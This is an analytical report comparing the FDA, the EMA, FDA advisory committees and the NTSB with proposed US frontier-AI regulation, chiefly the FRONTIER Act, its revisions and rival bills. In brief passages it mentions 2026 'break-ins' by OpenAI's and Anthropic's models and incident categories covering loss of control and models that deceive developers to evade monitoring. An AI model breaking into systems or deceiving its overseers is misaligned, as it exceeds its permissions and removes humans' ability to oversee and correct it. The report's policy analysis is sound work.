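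The approval of Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, is a stronger example of the FDA being too close to the industry it regulates. The drug's maker, Biogen, stopped two large trials in 2019 because they seemed certain to fail. It then analysed further data and argued that patients on a high dose had benefited in one of the trials. An advisory committee rejected this argument in November 2020, with ten members against and one uncertain. The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021. It used accelerated approval, a faster route that accepts an indirect sign of benefit, in this case the removal of protein deposits from the brain. Three committee members resigned, and Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year.

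Two House committees investigated the FDA's review of Biogen's Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm for 18 months and reported in December 2022 that the process was "rife with irregularities". They counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in one year, and found that the agency had not kept proper records of all its contacts. FDA staff had worked with Biogen on a joint briefing document for the advisory committee. The agency had assessed the drug under the ordinary standard for nine months, then switched to the accelerated route and approved it about three weeks later.

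This comes closer to capture, by Carpenter and Moss's standard, than anything in the Hush-A-Phone case. The public interest was fairly clear, since patients need evidence that a drug helps them when it is expensive and can cause brain swelling and bleeding. The FDA departed from its normal standard in Biogen's favour, and Biogen had worked hard to get that decision. But patient groups also campaigned for approval, and some FDA officials seem to have sincerely believed that the drug worked. Working closely with Biogen may have led them to that belief without anyone acting corruptly. Medicare, the public health insurer for older Americans, limited coverage mainly to patients in trials, and Biogen gave up the drug in 2024. Medicare thus corrected much of the FDA's error, but a public buyer could not do the same for a product that harms people who never bought it.

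Carpenter's own explanation of the FDA puts more weight on its reputation. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), he argues that the agency's officials care a great deal about what doctors, scientists, politicians and companies think of its competence. If they approve a dangerous drug, everyone can see the mistake, and their colleagues may remember it for decades. This fear counteracts industry pressure. A reputation for expertise also gives the agency more power than its statutes grant, because doctors and investors take its warnings seriously even when they aren't legally binding.

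The theory fits the Sarepta case well, but Aduhelm only partly. Carpenter would say that an agency has several audiences, and in the Aduhelm case patients' groups wanted approval while most outside scientists opposed it. A reputation also takes a long time to build. The FDA had held its approval power for more than 20 years when thalidomide made Kelsey famous, whereas a new AI regulator would have to make its first difficult decisions without such a record.

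### The cost of delayed drugs

Fear of blame can also make an agency too cautious. People harmed by a bad drug can often be identified and can sue, but patients who die waiting for a good one usually never know it. The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure this second kind of harm in a 1973 study of the 1962 amendments. Companies had introduced more than 40 new chemical drugs a year in the decade before the law, and about 16 a year afterwards. He estimated that, even after allowing for the bad drugs it kept out, the law hurt consumers about as much as a 5% to 10% tax on medicines would have.

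Critics replied that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962 and fell in other countries as well. In 1978, Henry Grabowski and two colleagues addressed this by comparing the United States with Britain, which had looser rules. Over the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell roughly sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. That suggests the law caused only part of the American decline.

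Critics also argue that Peltzman undervalued proof of effectiveness. He relied partly on the market to identify useless drugs, assuming that doctors would stop prescribing them. But when the FDA reviewed about 3,400 products that it had approved for safety alone between 1938 and 1962, it found about three in ten ineffective, and doctors had been prescribing many of them for years. Some experts still make this argument against proposals to loosen the rule. *Experts warn against decoupling safety and effectiveness from FDA approval* (Craven, 2025) reports their view that patients can't make a real choice without evidence.

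A simple condition captures the trade-off. Let *q* be the chance that a product is harmful and that review stops it, *H* the harm it would have done, *B* the benefit of a good product each month, and *t* the months of delay. Review does more good than harm if

*q* × *H* > (1 − *q*) × *B* × *t*

Suppose one application in ten is for a drug that would kill 20,000 people before anyone noticed, and each of the others is for a drug that would save 200 lives a month. If review catches every bad drug, it is worth up to about 11 months of delay. If only one in 20 is bad, the limit falls to about five months. The condition leaves out drugs that companies never develop because trials cost too much, which was much of Peltzman's complaint. The 1992 fees could help patients as well as companies because faster review reduces the delay *t*, provided that haste doesn't also reduce the catch rate *q*.

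### What the courts allowed

The FDA usually wins when it applies its approval power to products that Congress clearly placed under its authority. It has had more trouble extending that power to other products.

In 1996 the FDA claimed authority over tobacco so that it could restrict sales and advertising to children, arguing that nicotine is a drug and a cigarette is a device for delivering it. The Supreme Court ruled against the agency by five votes to four in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (2000). The majority reasoned that if the drug law applied, the FDA would have to ban cigarettes because they could never be safe, yet Congress had passed several laws that assumed they would stay on sale. The definition of a drug seemed to fit nicotine, but the majority didn't think that was enough to justify such a large new power. Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco in 2009.

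The second case concerned tests that a laboratory designs and runs itself, such as many genetic and cancer tests. The FDA had long claimed that these were medical devices but had mostly chosen not to regulate them. In 2024 it adopted a rule to bring them gradually under its device requirements. A federal court in Texas struck down the rule on 31 March 2025, and the government did not appeal. Following *Loper Bright*, the judge interpreted the statute himself and held that a laboratory test is a professional service, not a device.

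The dispute over whether remote access to Fable 5 was an export raised a similar question about AI. A statute could avoid that question by expressly covering access to a model as well as its sale.

Two days after the Texas ruling, the Supreme Court unanimously sided with the FDA over its refusal to let two companies sell flavoured e-cigarettes. An appeals court had found that the agency unfairly changed its requirements. The Supreme Court disagreed and sent the case back on a narrower point. The 2009 law clearly required companies to prove that a new tobacco product was appropriate for public health, so the dispute was about the FDA's procedure, not whether it had the power to refuse.

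### Fewer reviewers since 2025

Premarket approval requires enough staff to review applications. In 2025 the Trump administration eliminated 3,500 FDA positions, nearly 20% of the workforce, according to ITIF's *Preserving PDUFA Is Critical for US Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2025). Other staff, including reviewers, left by choice.

The effect on deadlines was modest at first. The agency's performance report shows that it met all ten of its main review goals for applications from fiscal 2024 and, on preliminary figures, eight of ten for fiscal 2025. The agency blames the loss of review staff for some of its missed goals, though some categories are so small that one late decision is enough to miss the goal. Deadlines measure only speed, and if overworked reviewers check less carefully, the harm may not appear for years.

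Industry fees did not protect the FDA from a presidential order that paused outside recruitment. The order cut new hires under the fee programme from 100 in fiscal 2024 to 24 in fiscal 2025, although the agency had money for more reviewers. Unspent fees rose from $297 million to $414 million over the year. Deeper cuts might even have stopped the fees, since the agency may collect them only if it also spends a minimum amount of public money on reviews.

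The shortage has continued. In November 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that the FDA was still rebuilding its drug and biologics divisions and that companies were finding the agency harder to deal with. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, had resigned earlier in the year. On 1 December, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reported that some analysts expected the agency to have no permanent head for the rest of President Trump's term.

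Drug companies might like a less demanding FDA, but they need it to have enough staff because, under premarket approval, they can't sell a drug until the agency approves it. Understaffing at the FDA therefore makes them wait longer, whereas understaffing at the SEC leaves the companies it regulates with less to fear. This gives the drug industry a reason to defend the FDA's capacity, and the next user fee agreements will soon give it an opportunity. Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* gives 15 January 2027 as the deadline for sending those agreements to Congress. More money would help only if the agency is also free to spend it on staff.

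## Expert bodies whose advice others decide on

The FDA judges the evidence on a drug and also decides whether the company can sell it. Some governments separate these jobs. Experts study the evidence and give advice, and ministers or another agency decide what to do. AI safety institutes already give advice, but laws rarely specify who must ask for it or respond to it. The law defines the roles of three older bodies more clearly: the European Medicines Agency, the FDA's outside advisory committees and the US National Transportation Safety Board.

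### The European Medicines Agency

A company that wants to sell a new medicine throughout the EU usually applies to the European Medicines Agency (EMA). A committee of experts from the national drug regulators examines the company's data and gives a scientific opinion. The European Commission then makes the binding decision, normally 67 days later, according to EMA (2024). National governments vote on the Commission's draft decision. If the draft differs from the committee's opinion, the Commission has to explain why in detail.

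The Alzheimer's drug lecanemab, which Eisai and Biogen sell as Leqembi, went through this procedure. It slows the disease a little but can cause swelling and bleeding in the brain. In July 2024 the committee advised against authorising it. The company asked for a second examination, and in November the committee recommended the drug for a narrower group, which EMA's *Leqembi recommended for treatment of early Alzheimer’s disease* describes as patients with no more than one copy of a gene variant called ApoE4. Patients with two copies are more likely to suffer the side effects.

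The Commission responded to this opinion in January 2025 by asking the committee to consider new safety information and whether the safety conditions were clear enough to work in practice, according to BioSpace's *Biogen, Eisai Continue Leqembi’s European Rally as CHMP Reaffirms Positive Opinion*. The committee kept its opinion in February. The national governments then failed to agree. Their appeal committee needed the votes of 55% of member states with at least 65% of the EU's population. Alzheimer Europe's *After Appeal Committee “no opinion” on lecanemab* (2025) reports that the appeal committee could not reach that majority on 7 April. The decision went back to the Commission, which authorised the drug on 15 April for the group the experts had chosen. The process took about five months instead of the usual two.

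The committee's opinion therefore prevailed even though the Commission had doubts and governments were divided. The Commission could have refused, but it would have had to publish a scientific argument that its own experts had just considered and rejected. There seems to be no published count of how often the Commission departs from the committee's opinions. Lecanemab is only one case, and the Commission may have come to agree with the committee.

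A company must submit its data to get an opinion from the EMA's committee, and it needs that opinion to get an authorisation. The committee therefore doesn't have to persuade companies to hand over evidence, as an AI safety institute does.

### Votes at the FDA

The FDA makes its own decisions but can first ask a committee of outside doctors, scientists and patient representatives to vote on a question. In *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) compared the votes at 376 meetings held from 2008 to 2015 with what the agency did next. They found that the FDA departed from the committee's recommendation after 22% of the meetings, or about 83.

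In three-quarters of the disagreements, the FDA was stricter than a committee that had voted in favour, and in the rest it was more lenient than a committee that had voted against. But Zhang and colleagues found that the agency was less likely than its advisers to make safety changes. The overall pattern looks more like a general reluctance to change things than a preference for strictness.

The FDA disagreed with its advisory committees more often on safety questions than on approvals, and more often when the committee itself was divided. The safety result probably rests on few cases. *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan 2019) reports that 271 of the meetings were about first approvals and 78 about new uses for existing products, which leaves 27 for everything else. Committee members' conflicts of interest did not predict disagreement. This is mildly reassuring about capture,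 but a conflict that influenced the committee and the agency in the same direction would not have shown up as disagreement.

Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, found that the FDA's actions matched the votes 88% of the time across 409 meetings on human drugs between 2010 and 2021. A later review, *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, summarises their finding that the agency followed positive votes more often than negative ones. This and Zhang and colleagues' finding can both be right, despite the apparent contradiction, if committees vote yes much more often than no. For example, if 300 of the 376 votes were positive, about 62 departures after a positive vote would be a rate of 21%, and about 21 departures after a negative vote would be a rate of 28%.

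High agreement between the FDA and its advisers doesn't prove that the advice has much influence. Both look at the same trials, and often they would have reached the same conclusion separately. The FDA also chooses the questions and writes much of the briefing material.

The more serious weakness is that the FDA can often choose not to consult its advisory committees. RAPS's *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval* describes a study in which 59% of the new drugs approved in 2011 had gone to a committee first, compared with only 6% of those approved in 2021. A 2007 law told the agency to consult a committee about any drug with a new active ingredient or explain in its decision letter why it hadn't, but such explanations are evidently easy to write. Some of the fall may be justified, since a drug that resembles several approved ones raises fewer new questions. But the FDA also approved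 ten drugs, including Aduhelm, after its advisers had voted against them, and it seldom went back to them before doing so, when their advice would have been most awkward for the agency.

The European Commission can't avoid advice by choosing which drug applications the EMA committee reviews, because the committee gives an opinion on every one. A government that wants independent advice on AI models to matter should probably not let the decision-maker choose which models the advisers see.

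### The National Transportation Safety Board

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States, and major rail, road, marine and pipeline accidents. It determines the probable cause and recommends changes, but it can't ground an aircraft, fine a railway or write a safety rule. Its one binding role is to hear appeals from pilots and sailors when other agencies take away their licences.

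Congress created the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation and separated it in 1974. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* explains that an honest investigation may have to blame the department, because it regulates transport. After a door panel blew out of a Boeing 737 in January 2024, the board blamed Boeing for the missing bolts but also found that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which is part of the department, had supervised the company ineffectively.

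The board's powers to collect evidence are much stronger than its powers to do anything about it. If a witness ignores a subpoena, the board can go to court, and the court can punish further refusal as contempt, according to the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*. In 2024 Congress also let the board demand design specifications and performance data from manufacturers and their suppliers, so that its engineers can simulate an accident independently. Most of these powers would have a fairly obvious equivalent if an AI model caused an accident:

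| What the NTSB can do | A possible equivalent for an AI incident |
|---|---|
| Enter the accident site and examine the wreckage | Enter the developer's offices and examine the computers involved |
| Inspect records and require recorded data | Read the logs of what the model did |
| Summon witnesses | Question the engineers under oath |
| Decide how to test the equipment, and who does it | Run the model again, with its safeguards on or off |
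| Require design specifications for its own simulations | Obtain the model's weights and enough detail to reproduce the failure |

The UK AI Security Institute can do none of this without the developer's consent.

### The duty to reply

When the board sends the transportation secretary a recommendation, the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* requires a written answer within 90 days. The secretary must say whether the department will adopt all, part or none of the recommendation, and give a timetable for whatever it adopts and reasons for whatever it refuses. The board puts the answers in a free public database. Companies and state governments also receive recommendations, but the duty to answer doesn't apply to them.

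In July 2026 the Department of Transportation (2026) updated its procedures for the first time since 1994. Its agencies must now answer urgent recommendations within 30 days and meet the board at least once a quarter. They must also tell the department's leaders when a recommendation has stalled because of its cost or difficulty. These rules make it harder for an agency to ignore advice it dislikes, but the agency can still reject it.

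The board has issued more than 15,700 recommendations, and it counts 82% of the 13,000 or so it has closed as implemented. An older NTSB press release gave almost the same rate when the total was about 12,100. This overstates compliance, because the board itself judges whether a response is good enough and accepts alternatives that achieve the same purpose. The rate also excludes open recommendations, even those the recipient has refused for years. At the end of 2025, the board considered the response unacceptable on 197 open recommendations to federal transport agencies and the Coast Guard, including 62 to the road safety regulator and 60 to the FAA. If every open recommendation counted as a failure, the rate would be roughly two-thirds.

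Two-thirds is still impressive for a body that can't force anyone to follow its advice. But the rate counts a small change to a training manual the same as a new safety system for a whole industry, and it doesn't reflect how long each change took.

### Fifty years of advice about trains

Positive train control automatically slows or stops a train if the driver misses a signal, goes too fast or enters a section of track where people are working. The first accident the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated that the system could have prevented was a 1969 collision between two commuter trains in Darien, Connecticut, which killed four people. In 1970 the board asked the Federal Railroad Administration, the rail regulator, to study the system. By about 1990 it had put the system on its list of most wanted improvements. Over 50 years the board investigated more than 150 accidents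 that the system could have prevented, which killed almost 300 people, according to the NTSB's *Testimony on Amtrak* (2019).

The regulator's reason for refusing was cost. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Benefits and Costs of Positive Train Control* (2004), the agency found in 1994 that the costs would far exceed the safety benefits, and an advisory committee reached the same conclusion in 1999. The 2004 study estimated that installing the more extensive version of positive train control would cost $2.0 billion to $3.7 billion and prevent accidents costing $40 million to $96 million a year. Even with the most favourable of these figures, the safety benefits would take more than 20 years to cover the cost.

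The regulator's contractor thought the system might also bring shippers and road users benefits worth billions of dollars a year, by speeding up rail freight and moving goods off the roads. Railroads disputed this. If the contractor was right, the railroads would have paid for the system while receiving less than 6% of the benefits, so they had little reason to install it voluntarily.

In September 2008 a commuter train driver in the Chatsworth district of Los Angeles missed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. About a month later Congress required positive train control on major lines by 2015. The railroads had to develop much of the technology first, and Congress moved the deadline to 2018 and then, for many of them, to 2020. The Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced on 29 December that the system was working on all 57,536 miles of required routes.

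The industry's cost estimates had risen to about $10 billion by 2013, according to *Positive Train Control* (2013), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. At the regulator's highest estimate of the safety benefit, it would take a century to recover that much. So it isn't obvious that the regulator was wrong to resist the advice, or that the board should have had the power to impose it. The board's job is to say what would prevent accidents, and someone else has to ask whether the money would save more lives elsewhere. But past accidents can understate the risk of a rare disaster, such as a collision that releases toxic gas in a city. The 1994 decision also depended on cost figures from the railroads, whereas the board's own evidence, though excellent, was about the accidents.

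In January 2021 the board closed three of its recommendations on train control as "acceptable action" (NTSB, 2021). One was to the railroad CSX, after a 1996 collision that killed 11 people. These recommendations now count towards the 82%, although when the board closed them the railroads had been legally required for 12 years to install the system.

Advice can work much faster when the change is easy to make and the danger is clear. After an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) issued two urgent recommendations about the helicopter route in March, and the transportation secretary acted at once. The remaining problems were harder to fix. The board made 50 recommendations in its final report in January 2026. Six months later, its chairwoman complained in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman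 Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* (Homendy, 2026) that many serious safety gaps were no closer to a solution and that Congress had gone on holiday without finishing a bill.

### Power over evidence and power over results

The NTSB can compel access, but its conclusions are only advice. People discussing AI safety institutes can easily overlook this combination if they treat enforcement powers as a single package. A legislature can give an institute the right to examine a model and its logs and to question its engineers without also letting it block a release or impose a fine.

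This design avoids much of the litigation that has slowed the SEC and the FCC, although a company can still fight a subpoena. Federal law also keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to hide their mistakes. Without this protection, an institute that published findings about a model might meet much more resistance from the developer's lawyers than from its engineers.

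Companies have less incentive to capture the board than to capture an agency that approves products, but they still have some, because a finding of fault can badly damage a manufacturer's reputation. The board also lets manufacturers and airlines contribute staff to its investigations. These companies know the equipment best, but they have an interest in where the blame falls. The board's own investigators write the conclusions, and its subpoena power lets them check what the companies tell them.

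Advisory bodies still need protection from the government they advise. President Trump dismissed Alvin Brown, a member of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in May 2025. The possible exception in *Trump v. Slaughter* for bodies that only investigate and inform might not cover the NTSB, because it also decides licence appeals. If Congress wanted to protect the head of an AI safety institute from dismissal, it would be safer not to give the institute any judicial role.

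The NTSB's strongest powers begin only after an accident. That is reasonable for aircraft, because other agencies certify them before they fly, but nobody in the United States has to certify a frontier model. An AI institute with the same powers could have investigated the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in 2026. To find a dangerous ability before release, it would need a right of access that didn't depend on an accident, and someone else would need the power to act on its findings.

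## Bills to create a federal AI regulator in the United States

In late 2026 Congress had several proposals to give a federal body power over model developers. The most detailed was the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July. It would make the largest developers hire private verifiers and let the commerce secretary suspend a model in an emergency. But outside an emergency, it would give the government little power over a developer that ignored its verifier, and in November Trahan proposed to change that.

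### Who the bill covers and what they must report

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Developers in a higher tier also have all the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release; report serious incidents |
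| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register; report on risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its safety measures are adequate |

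The top tier would probably include only a handful of companies, almost certainly Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic among them. According to an argument quoted in a release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, tying coverage to spending leaves smaller companies free to build products without federal red tape.

Under the revenue test, a laboratory that sells nothing would stay in the lowest tier even if it spent billions. The bill also lets the regulator raise the thresholds but not lower them. If developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could bring those models under the law.

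In a safety framework, a developer explains how it decides whether a model is too dangerous to release or to use inside the company. The developer picks its own risk thresholds, within minimum requirements that the regulator would have 180 days to write. The annual auditor checks whether the developer followed its framework. This gives companies a reason to promise as little as they can, so how strict the frameworks are depends largely on the minimum requirements.

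The bill would require all frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. The term covers theft of a model's weights, loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring. It includes incidents during internal use, so the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in 2026 would probably have counted, although the bill doesn't define loss of control. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, also wanted to add rules on containing models.

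Employees often learn of such incidents first, but the bill does little to protect them. Any member of the public could report an incident confidentially, so Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* slightly overstates the problem when it says whistleblowers have no way to report a violation. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, more accurately objects that an employee who reported an incident could still lose their job. The sponsors' June 2026 draft had included protection against retaliation.

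### A regulator that works through private verifiers

A new official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security, would write the rules, receive the reports and license the verifiers. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the bill establishes this post in a single line of its definitions. The bill provides no money for the work except fees to cover the cost of registration. The official would have no staff and six months to write three sets of rules, including the first federal standards for judging AI verifiers.

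The under secretary would have no right to test a model. The verifiers, which are private organisations, would do that instead. They could examine a developer's records, staff and systems, and would report at least every six months. They would judge whether the developer's measures achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. Nobody can yet measure the benefits or the risk well, so two competent verifiers could easily disagree.

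Supporters see the lack of detail as an advantage. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that licensing verifiers keeps the law flexible as models and safety methods change. Fathom, a group that promotes this approach, says verifiers would compete to improve their methods and the government could revoke the licence of any verifier whose work failed. *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, in the Washington Examiner, reported industry objections to similar provisions in the June draft, specifically to the audits and the amount of data developers would have to share.

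Verifiers would have a reason to report problems, because a verifier would lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a proper fix. But licensed verifiers would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, and the developer would choose which verifier to hire. Company auditors have the same conflict of interest, which is partly why Congress created a board to inspect them.

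After a bad report, the developer has 14 days to tell the verifier what it has done or intends to do. The verifier then gives an opinion on whether that is enough, and the developer sends the opinion to the under secretary. The bill sets no penalty for a developer that submits the required documents but makes none of the recommended changes. If the developer's published framework required the changes, the government could fine the developer for violating it. Otherwise the government would have to wait until the danger was great enough for an emergency order.

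### Emergency orders and fines

The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. A provisional order would take effect immediately and last up to 45 days. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, at which the secretary would have to show adequate evidence. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after a new finding of danger.

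This is a clear improvement on the letter that shut down Anthropic's Fable 5 in June. The secretary would have to describe what caused the risk, state what would end the order, and notify Congress within three days. But except on constitutional grounds, no court could review a provisional order until the secretary issued a final one. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so a similar dispute could be over before a judge looked at the evidence. The secretary would have to consult the under secretary but could overrule them, so the politician and the technical staff could still disagree about a model, as may have happened in June.

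The bill would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It would not stop officials from restricting a model for another reason, such as keeping American technology from a rival, and companies could still agree to informal requests. A separate bill from Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Congress would have to reconcile the two bills.

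Defying an emergency order could cost a company $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could face up to ten years in prison. For most other breaches, the maximum is $1 million per violation for each day it continues. A single violation that lasted four weeks would cost at most $28 million. Even if the fine were certain, it would not deter the developer in the first section's example, which gained $40 million by skipping a safety test. Several violations at once would cost more, but the EU's maximum of 3% of turnover is much larger for a company with a turnover of tens of billions of dollars.

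The regulator could not impose any of these fines itself. The US attorney general would have to sue, which avoids the constitutional problem the SEC faced in *Jarkesy* but recreates the FCC's dependence on the Justice Department. The bill reduces that dependence by letting state attorneys general sue too, if they have signed up to receive the reports. But a federal lawsuit over the same violations would pause or prevent the states' cases. A US attorney general who wanted to protect a company could therefore sue it first and settle cheaply.

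The bill's registration requirement is similarly limited. A large developer would have to file its name, address and main owners before it could legally develop or operate a frontier model, but the under secretary could not reject or cancel the filing. The FCC can remove a misbehaving company from its robocall database, but the AI regulator would have no such power over its registered developers.

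### Trahan's revisions

On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated bill, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would set up an Office of AI Security, which addresses the complaint about the one-line regulator, though the office would still need a budget. The bill would also guarantee evaluators access to what they need and preserve state laws stronger than the federal one.

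The most important additions are probably corrective orders and government assignment of verifiers. A corrective order would let the government require a developer to fix a problem before it became an emergency. Congress gave the FDA similar intermediate powers in 2007, after the Vioxx controversy. How useful the orders are will depend on the final wording, especially on how much evidence the regulator needs to issue an order and whether it takes effect while the company appeals.

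These changes move the bill closer to what its critics had asked for. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups called for binding standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. The July bill met the demand for audits and only part of the demand for standards.

### What California and New York already require

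As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. The Illinois bill had passed shortly before the June draft appeared, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

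California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. All frontier developers must publish a report with each new model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert the authorities within 24 hours. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. The state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

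The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so New York can't enforce it yet. It has a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The attorney general will be able to seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Neither state law requires an outside audit or lets the state stop a model, so in most respects the federal bill is stronger. The states would mainly lose the chance to pass stricter laws later, for example if a president appointed a commerce secretary who had no interest in the subject. The bill gives no starting date for its limits on the states, so they would presumably apply at once, but developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks. California might therefore have to stop enforcing its law months before anything replaced it.

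The meaning of "new" is also uncertain. The state could argue that obligations in force since January 2026 aren't new, even though the sponsors' summary lists California's law as a target. After *Loper Bright*, a court would decide that question without deferring to the under secretary.

The June draft covered more subjects than the July bill, but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft's restrictions on state laws would have expired after three years. The July bill has no expiry date. Narrowing the subjects won some support. The campaign group Public Knowledge opposed the June draft but endorsed the July bill, according to an announcement by Trahan on Capitol Releases. Some Republicans also dislike overriding the states, and the Washington Examiner quoted Representative Chip Roy as calling the idea a "non-starter".

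### Evidence from pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether the government should assign verifiers comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Many factories there had to commission a yearly environmental audit, and each chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative with the state's pollution regulator and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

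The experiment ran for two years and covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly selected about half for a new system and left the rest under the old one. Under the new system, each plant got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians remeasured some of the same chimneys and pipes. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

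The old system was largely useless. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, when the real figure was about 59%. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had complied. The plants also cut their pollution, and the dirtiest ones cut it most. Some auditors worked under both systems and were more truthful under the new one, so changing the incentives seems to have mattered more than choosing honest auditors.

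The Gujarat experiment supports Trahan's revision, but only in combination with the other changes it tested. It changed who chose the auditor, who paid, how much, and whether anyone checked the work, so it can't show what assignment would achieve alone. If a developer paid its assigned verifier directly and nobody repeated the tests, the arrangement would include only part of what worked in Gujarat.

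Checking the verifiers' work would also be harder for AI than for pollution. A technician can measure the smoke from a chimney again and compare the result with the auditor's. A second team could repeat a verifier's test of whether a model helps with a cyberattack, but it could not test whether the developer's measures were "acceptable" overall. The July bill would let the under secretary order extra assessments to reproduce a verifier's findings, but these would catch careless or dishonest testing better than bad judgement.

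The market is also much smaller. Gujarat had hundreds of plants, so an auditor that upset one plant's owner could find work at another. A verifier of very large developers might have only five or six possible clients. Random assignment would stop a developer from dismissing a strict verifier, but the verifier's staff might still hope to work for that developer one day.

The plants probably cleaned up because the regulator could punish them, even by closing them down. Honest reports under the July bill would often have led only to an exchange of letters. Congress would therefore lose much of the benefit of assigned verifiers and corrective orders if it adopted only one of them.

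### Three other proposals

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework on 7 October under which NIST would write enforceable safety standards. Developers could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that the model met those standards (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). This is close to premarket approval, except that an auditor decides instead of a government agency. An auditor that could delay a launch worth billions of dollars would face far more pressure than one that only wrote reports, so the lesson from Gujarat about who hires the auditor would matter even more.

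Anthropic drafted its own bill, which Politico published on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety campaigners called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act. It would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic admitted that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

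The June shutdown of Fable 5 gives Anthropic a good reason to want a judge involved. Requiring a judge's involvement need not cause a dangerous delay, because a court can act within hours if it has to. Evidence is a harder problem, because the government would need to know a lot about a model to persuade a judge, but the developer understands the model much better and the government might never have tested it.

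Anthropic's proposed bill defines a catastrophe as more than 50 casualties, and the FRONTIER Act and SB 53 use practically the same threshold. The latter two apply it to the risk of such harm, so nobody has to die first. The Tom's Hardware headline *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* nevertheless suggests that many people would have to die before the law applied, and *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties* (Kyrylenko, 2026) emphasises the same figure. The number is still open to criticism, since a model that could kill 40 people would fall outside all three measures.

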